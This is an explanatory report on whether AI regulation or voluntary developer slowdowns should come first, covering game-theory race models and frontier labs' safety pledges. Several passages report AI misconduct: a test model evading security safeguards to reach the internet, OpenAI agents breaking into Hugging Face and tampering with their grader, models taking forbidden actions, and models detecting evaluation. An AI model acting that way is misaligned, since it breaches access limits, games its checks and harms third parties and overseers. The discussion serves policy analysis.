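# AI Regulation or Voluntary Slowdowns: Which Should Come First, and Will Developers Stop on Their Own?

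## What could be paused, and what the dispute is about

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) release more capable models every few months, and a growing number of people, including the heads of the largest developers, think the work is moving too fast for safety measures to keep up. They disagree about what should happen first. Some want binding rules before any slowdown by the companies, or instead of one. Some want the companies to slow down now, before the law requires it. Others want neither, or want the most advanced work to end permanently. On 30 November 2026, the two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, both asked for shared or legal limits on development, and the United States had no federal law imposing any.

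Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out the company's case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He still wants to slow down, and he asks for a law with five elements. One of them, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. His case depends heavily on his belief that careful work can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Readers who doubt it will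 find a slowdown insufficient.

A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They ask for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. Neither company proposes a halt. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the companies differ mainly on who decides, with OpenAI relying on an agreement among laboratories and giving governments no specific role, and Anthropic relying on the law.

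That law does not yet exist at the federal level. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector* reports that the Republicans who led Congress through 2025 and 2026 favoured voluntary frameworks. President Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, which improves the odds of legislation, but a bill would still face a possible veto and, in most cases, need 60 votes in the Senate. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* therefore expects state laws to keep setting the baseline.

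A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity, such as one training run or one release. A slowdown, or "pacing", reduces the rate at which capabilities advance without stopping them completely. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes pacing as giving companies adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming the work. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as delaying the date when AI above a specified level appears in a given jurisdiction. A company that did its safety work quickly could meet Amodei's description without any delay, and so would not be pacing under the second definition. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes the same distinction more generally, between measures intended to slow progress and measures that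 slow it as a consequence of requiring safety before a specific development.

### The stages at which a developer could stop

A frontier model has general capabilities at or near the highest level reached so far. Developers build these models in stages, and a pause has different effects at each stage.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data and acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Pausing here means delaying or interrupting the run that would produce the next generation of models. Such a pause has a clear date and affects one large, expensive project, but much other work continues. When Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, smaller research went on, and Amodei acknowledges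 that this research will make up part of the lost time.

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the pretrained model tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. This stage produces much of a model's skill as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. It also produces some of the model's bad behaviour, because careless scoring rewards cheating. If the developer pauses this training, the model stays at the ability it has reached, and the developer can later resume from a saved copy. A company that pauses only pretraining can keep improving its current model through reinforcement learning, so a promise to delay "the next model" may restrain the company less than it appears to.

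When OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models in September 2026, it stopped evaluation as well as training. A developer needs test results to judge whether it can safely go on, but tests of capable agents carry risks of their own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

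Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it sells the model. Engineers use the model to write code and run experiments, including experiments that lead to its successor. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, happens at this stage, and it is called "full" when no human takes part. A pause at this stage can forbid one use and allow others. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, which gives people time to study the model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that researchers may not use the model to raise the capabilities of later ones during the wait, but they may use it for security and safety research once the company has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60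 to 90 days.

Release makes the model available to customers. Pausing at this stage protects the public from misuse by outsiders and costs the company revenue, but the company can still use the model to build the next one. Amodei's requests show concern shifting to earlier stages. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he compared frontier models to airplanes and asked for government power to block or reverse their release if they failed safety tests. By November he wanted official powers over training and internal use too. If the main danger is AI doing AI research, a rule that applies only at release comes too late.

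None of these pauses would switch off existing products. If developers stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out.

### The possible orders

The case for regulating first is that a law reaches every developer, including the unwilling ones. Amodei wrote in September that regulation covering all American frontier companies is the most effective method of pacing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes that passage in order to attack it. If regulation comes first, no company has to slow down until its domestic rivals must do the same. The weakness of this approach is delay. Turan reports that Amodei warned in June that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years Congress can take to act. There is also the question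 of whether domestic or international action should come first. AI Futures Project had published a plan in which international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but has since suggested that starting at home may be better.

A voluntary slowdown can also come first, with companies holding back now and a later law making the restraint general and permanent. Amodei presents Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards a framework that he wants Congress to enact, and does not think they are enough on their own. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, but argued that one company backing out of its promises is enough to endanger the public. David Sacks, a former Trump official and a critic of the companies, also dared OpenAI and Anthropic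 in September to slow down without waiting for the government. In a post quoted in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), he wrote that if they refused, their appeals would prove to be a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they govern.

Rules might instead replace a slowdown. On this view, the state should require audits, incident reports and liability for harm, and let any developer that meets the standard go as fast as it can. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, as summarised by The National Law Review, takes this approach, with enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supports part of this approach. He favours independent safety evaluators but also wants companies to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI", as White reports in *AI leaders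 support call to slow pace of frontier development*. In practice, such rules are hard to separate from a slowdown, because a test that few models pass will slow everyone down, whether or not it was meant to.

Amodei's position in November comes closest to wanting both regulation and a voluntary slowdown. He asks for a law and delays a training run in the same essay, and his fifth principle would write pacing into the law by tying gains in capability to gains in safety. Critics doubt that the company will push as hard for the law as its essays suggest. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says that Anthropic has so far backed only one federal bill, which attempted none of what the essay describes. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's conduct, but it doesn't address whether regulation and a voluntary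 slowdown should be combined.

People who oppose both regulation and a slowdown argue that a slower America would let China catch up, and that burdensome rules would shut out small competitors and leave the field to firms that can afford to comply. The American Conservative makes the second argument at length and calls the likely result a cartel. Neither argument requires believing that AI is harmless, but Trump has also called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. China's foreign ministry also rejected a slowdown and accused the American companies of "fearmongering". In mid-September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that consensus on federal regulation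 was almost unimaginable that year.

The last position is a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose along with a pause on advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model may later pose, so approving models one at a time is bound to fail and may legitimize dangerous work. Their argument supports a ban. If they are right, the problem is not limited to Amodei's plan, because rules first and a voluntary bridge both depend on somebody being able to tell when it is safe to continue.

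### The 2023 letter and Amodei's change of view

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an earlier call for a pause in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It did not ask them to stop AI development in general. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit them, and developers would help policymakers build up regulators, certification and liability rules.

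Tens of thousands of people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Within the six months, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Amodei was asking for rules at the time. According to The American Conservative, he urged a Senate committee in 2023 to set up a system of testing and auditing.

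Amodei still thinks that a pause "made little sense back then", because the laboratories would have had little to do with the time. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so research on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, and he believes that even one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk. His objection is stronger against the technical half of the letter than against the rest, since legislators could have used six months to design a regulator whether or not GPT-4 was worth studying.

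Amodei gives two reasons for his change of view. One, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its own successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides some outside support. It examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the gain to AI, WSOC-TV reports. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and does not show that AI can run a research programme alone. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* treats the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research as a premise that the case for pacing must first establish.

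Amodei's other reason is an incident in July 2026. A large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, without being asked to. They also tried to interfere with the program that graded their work. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast is his own judgement, and the incident alone does not establish the date.

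Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test took actions their developers had not planned or had forbidden, and some broke into websites, so far without significant consequences, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. These reports make it harder to treat the affair as one company's mistake. Members of both parties in Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack with bills. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's first essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September. Berkowitz observed the next morning that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

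## Why a developer rarely stops alone

The executives who endorsed Amodei's September essay may all want a slower industry, but each still has a reason to keep going. A company that holds back takes the loss alone, while everyone shares the added safety, including rivals that kept going. Roger Alford, a law professor and former official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks this is why the laboratories have asked for permission to coordinate. He says they do not want to disarm alone while their rivals advance at full speed, according to the French technology site Clubic.

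### A game for two developers

A game with invented payoffs illustrates why a developer rarely stops alone. Two developers in equal positions each choose whether to pause or continue without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs combine profit and safety, and higher is better.

| What the developer does | Payoff if its rival pauses | Payoff if its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 4 | −3 |
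| Continues | 7 | 1 |
| Continues and pays a fine F | 7 − F | 1 − F |

Suppose first that there is no fine. If the rival pauses, a developer gets 7 by continuing and 4 by pausing. If the rival continues, the developer gets 1 by continuing and −3 by pausing. Continuing is better in both cases, so both developers continue and each gets 1, although each would get 4 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because a developer that fully trusts its rival's promise to pause still gains 3 by breaking its own.

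A government could fine any developer that continues. A fine of 2 would change nothing, since continuing would still give a higher payoff whatever the rival does. With a fine of 3.5, continuing against a rival that pauses yields 3.5, which is less than the 4 from pausing, but continuing against a rival that continues yields −2.5, which is still better than the −3 from pausing. Each developer therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and two outcomes are stable, one where both pause and one where both continue. The same holds for any fine F between 3 and 4. In this range, a developer pauses only if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is greater than 4 − F. That probability must be above 50 percent with a fine of 3.5 and above 80 percent with a fine of 3.2.

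Above 4, beliefs about the rival stop mattering. With a fine of 5, continuing yields 2 or −4, and pausing is better either way.

A weak rule therefore needs verification. A fine of 3.2 is enough if inspectors can show each developer that the other has stopped, but it may achieve nothing without them. A strong rule changes the choice without requiring rivals to trust one another, provided that the authority catches offenders. If the authority imposes a fine of 5 only half the time, each developer faces an expected fine of 2.5, and both go back to continuing.

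### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

Real developers also choose how careful to be while they continue. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so more caution slows a team down. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

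A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds a risk ε of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain, εse/μ, equals this loss. That gives a safety level of s = μ/(en) and a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(en). Where μ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

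With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five. A larger μ, which means that skill matters more than cutting corners, also lowers the risk.

The three researchers were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. They compared this version with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which every team knows everyone's. For two teams with μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent in this version to about 67 percent in both of the others. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. Adding teams usually raises the risk too,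 except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

The model makes strong assumptions: the first AI settles everything, complete precautions remove all danger, every team dislikes every other team equally, and each team chooses its safety level only once. It also leaves out regulators, although Armstrong and colleagues note that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous outcome. The assumption that the first AI settles everything fits today's market poorly, since companies repeatedly overtake each other. It would fit much better if AI began to build its own successors and a small lead grew quickly.

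### When companies can watch and respond

Companies can also change speed after seeing what their rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two firms that care only about profit might then slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm picks a speed at every moment, from a full stop to the maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability stays at or below what safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. This risk affects each firm somewhat like the fine in the two-developer game.

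When the danger is low, firms that start level cannot sustain a slowdown. When it is high, pacing is stable, but a race in which no one ever slows down is not. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, just as with a fine between 3 and 4. In one worked case, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to make slowing down alone a mistake. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader's same first step would lead to lasting safety.

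Secrecy makes pacing harder. When firms see each other's models only after release, a firm that breaks an understanding can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing survives only if that delay is short. The 2013 finding that information is dangerous comes from a model in which a company can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In the newer model, a company can respond to cheating by speeding up, and that threat deters cheating. Developers keep responding to one another, so the newer result is probably the better guide, at least for companies that are roughly level.

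A company that learns it is behind may take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they adjusted to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of one such game. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, and the unsafe move always earns more in any single round. At the end of the game, however, a company that made many unsafe moves is more likely to lose everything it has earned. The company that took the risks bears this danger, which gives it a reason to hold back, and that reason is weaker when the danger falls on everyone.

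*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that a catastrophe shared by both sides cancels out of the comparison between waiting and moving first, which leaves only the fear of being beaten. Its disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh appears to be about whether a company's own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. If a rival will reach the same dangerous capability within weeks regardless, restraint gives up a commercial advantage and adds very little safety.

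*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives rough estimates of the size of these forces. In its model, three laboratories divide their computing power among research on stronger models, safety and serving customers. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but reaching stronger AI earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If the rule can delay them by no more than a year, the chance is still 47 percent.

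A racing laboratory needs a much larger safety gain to accept delay than an industry acting together would, mostly because it is competing for the prize. The industry accepts another month of delay if that month reduces the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percent (1 percent here means 0.01), while a racing laboratory requires 8.3 percent. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 of that, ignoring the danger to the other laboratories for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry becomes much less safe than it would be if the same limit bound everyone. A promise by all three laboratories to move at the common pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

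Safety requirements without a speed limit also achieve less than they seem to. If a rule makes every laboratory raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but the laboratories respond by racing faster. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which sets up audits but does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

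The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. These percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the model cannot prove that real companies race this hard. It is more useful for comparing policies, and in that comparison a rule that binds everyone does much better than one company's restraint.

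### What delay costs a company

The leading American developers are close enough together that a short delay matters. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. It also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download and some of which come from China, trail closed ones by only about four months. A company that paused for that long while others advanced could end up selling something customers can get elsewhere for much less.

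Anthropic's 2026 results suggest how quickly a developer's growth can slow when its models fall behind. Its revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter and by 45 percent in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when users disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions a seasonal explanation. He expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter because Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic ahead again. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 after OpenAI had released Astra, even though Amodei had been calling for slower releases of new capabilities.

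Anthropic described some of these pressures in the prospectus (S-1) for its initial public offering, which it filed publicly on 26 October 2026. More than 80 percent of its latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. In an earlier draft that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Many customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time, and five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Anthropic also warned in the filing that its own precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't accept such limits, Yeni Şafak reports.

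A prospectus lists everything that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning that something "could" happen is weak evidence that it will. Customers tend to move to the newest version of Claude because it is available. If no developer had released anything for six months, many of them would presumably have kept paying for the old one. The 80 percent figure on new models is therefore a better guide to what a developer would lose by pausing alone than to what it would lose if all developers paused. The two-developer game has the same difference, with a payoff of −3 for pausing alone and 4 for pausing together.

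Developers also face pressure to continue because they use their own models for research. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. On that reading, a company that stopped using its best model for research would fall behind on the next model as well as on current sales. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes another warning from the prospectus, that using AI to speed up the company's own research may push capabilities ahead of its safety work. Safety work and new models also use the same chips and researchers. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic used 6 percent of its AI research computing for safety in one sample week in July.

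Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could total as much as $807 billion, and it would still have to pay for the ones it cannot cancel during a pause. Chips that are not training a new model could still serve customers or run safety experiments, though. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. A delay of weeks would not threaten its survival, but the company could lose ground to OpenAI and Google.

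OpenAI makes a similar complaint from the other side. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI gave no figure, and a company asking for common rules has an interest in saying that caution put it at a disadvantage. The uncertainty it describes is still real, and in the two-developer game with a moderate fine, the same uncertainty keeps both developers from stopping.

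OpenAI has published its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the company wants to use this measure, with other tests, as a common benchmark. According to Fudenberg and Koh's account, such openness should help companies hold back together. It would help more if companies also disclosed how carefully they train and monitor their models, since a rival's capability score alone mainly shows a company how hard it must work to keep up.

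One answer is that companies should slow down anyway, and Altman took that position in September. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that pacing would be "well worth this cost", that competition among American companies could not justify recklessness, and that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation to act. By the end of November, OpenAI was citing the cost of its own pause as a reason for shared standards. The two positions are compatible, but the second suggests that OpenAI does not want to keep bearing that cost alone.

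### The "race to the top"

Amodei accepts that competition can drive safety down, but argues that it can also drive safety up. In what he calls a "race to the top," a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and attracts employees and customers because of it, which gives rivals a reason to copy it.

Amodei's main example is recruiting. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

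The mechanism is plausible because a few researchers can matter a great deal to an AI company and can choose their employer. But the evidence is his own account, and he does not name the practices or the companies. Zvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about a practice because they expect the company to like the answer, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits want. Zvi still thinks the effect is usually good.

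Zvi's larger objection is that the method speeds up AI development. Amodei concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Zvi replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and draws others into both races. That might be justified if the safety standard at the top were good enough, but he considers it "woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own admission, a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front. Amodei responds that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi thinks the company sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

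The two-developer game helps show how large a reward for pausing the race to the top would have to offer. Such a reward, in recruits or goodwill, works just like a fine for continuing. Neither developer pauses if the reward is worth less than 3, and both do if it is worth more than 4. Publishing a risk report or admitting outside evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with a company's lead, so a modest reward may be enough. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit evaluators with access close to an employee's, but Zvi finds that both companies have delivered less access than they promised. Slowing down would require a far larger reward because it means giving up the lead itself.

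Anthropic does not appear to rely on such a reward for speed. Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that pacing is something the whole industry must do, although Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own.

### Whether customers punish unsafe products

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argues that competition already gives laboratories a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, according to Clubic. He says customers will never buy a dangerous product, so a company that offers one will fall behind. He compares this to a carmaker that declines to sell a faster car until it has mastered the car's safety, which he says is very different from giving up on building better cars. On this view, a company makes no sacrifice by holding back an unsafe model, and needs neither a law nor an agreement with its rivals to do so.

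The argument is strongest for faults that hurt the buyer. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and businesses of that size can test what they buy and switch to another supplier. Zvi lists data retention among the problems with Anthropic's Fable model in the third quarter. A coding agent that deletes its user's files would lose customers quickly, so its developer would have a strong reason to fix it.

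Pressure from customers is much weaker when the harm falls on somebody else. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI. The attack also happened before any sale, and customers cannot refuse a product that a company uses only in its own research. Customers are also in a worse position than the developer to tell which products are dangerous, and even the developer cannot always be sure. Anthropic's draft prospectus said that the company's ability to assess a model's safety faced a "significant limitation", because the model might detect that it was being tested, and that some capabilities might come to light only after release.

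Gan's model can be used to test a generous version of Zuckerberg's claim. If customers, insurers and courts together made each laboratory count the full danger its own research creates, instead of one third of it, the laboratories would slow down a great deal. In the illustrative case, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. It would stay well above the 6 percent under the common rule, because each laboratory would still want to win the prize.

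## What companies have promised about stopping

Most leading developers have safety frameworks that set out conditions under which they would stop. These policies link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a company says it will require. If rivals believed each other's promises, each could hold back with less fear of being overtaken. The promises are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own at any time, though some state laws now require developers to publish a framework.

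### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each requiring stricter safeguards than the last. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted their own policies. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the three and found that each set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

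In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise has no exception for a company whose rivals continue. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it could avoid stopping, without breaking the promise, by raising them.

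For more than two years, Anthropic left its pledge to pause in place but made the trigger less specific. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes. In October 2024, the company replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the danger threshold. It also allowed six months of accumulated improvements between full assessments, up from three. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Anthropic gave practical reasons, such as that the three-month interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. These reasons are sensible, but a vaguer trigger also makes it easier for a company to conclude that its models haven't reached it.

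As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But even this version said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

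### What replaced Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not use or steal a very capable model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

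Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
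- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic's reason is the collective action problem described in the previous section. It wrote that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

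In the two-developer game, the new policy describes a company that pauses if its rival does. This is better than always continuing, and two companies that both followed the policy could hold back together. But the policy requires evidence before any duty to delay begins, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. When it cannot see what a rival is doing, it is free to continue. The first promise is also narrow in today's market, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Amodei in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

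Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he accepts that the new document will have some influence on the company, but says its basic design principle is flexibility. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode lists the change among his complaints, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also says that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting California's AI law and aggressively filtering biological content, but these don't restore a promise that outsiders could hold the company to.

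In the policy, Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises do not cover. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if that were true, or why he would then stop.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to proceed. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create most of the danger anyway.

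### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Whether Anthropic has to delay anything depends on whether it has reached its threshold for automated research, which can happen in two ways. The first is that its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic defines this as a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. If a model's effective scale grew 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at the doubled rate, because that year would contain two normal years of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

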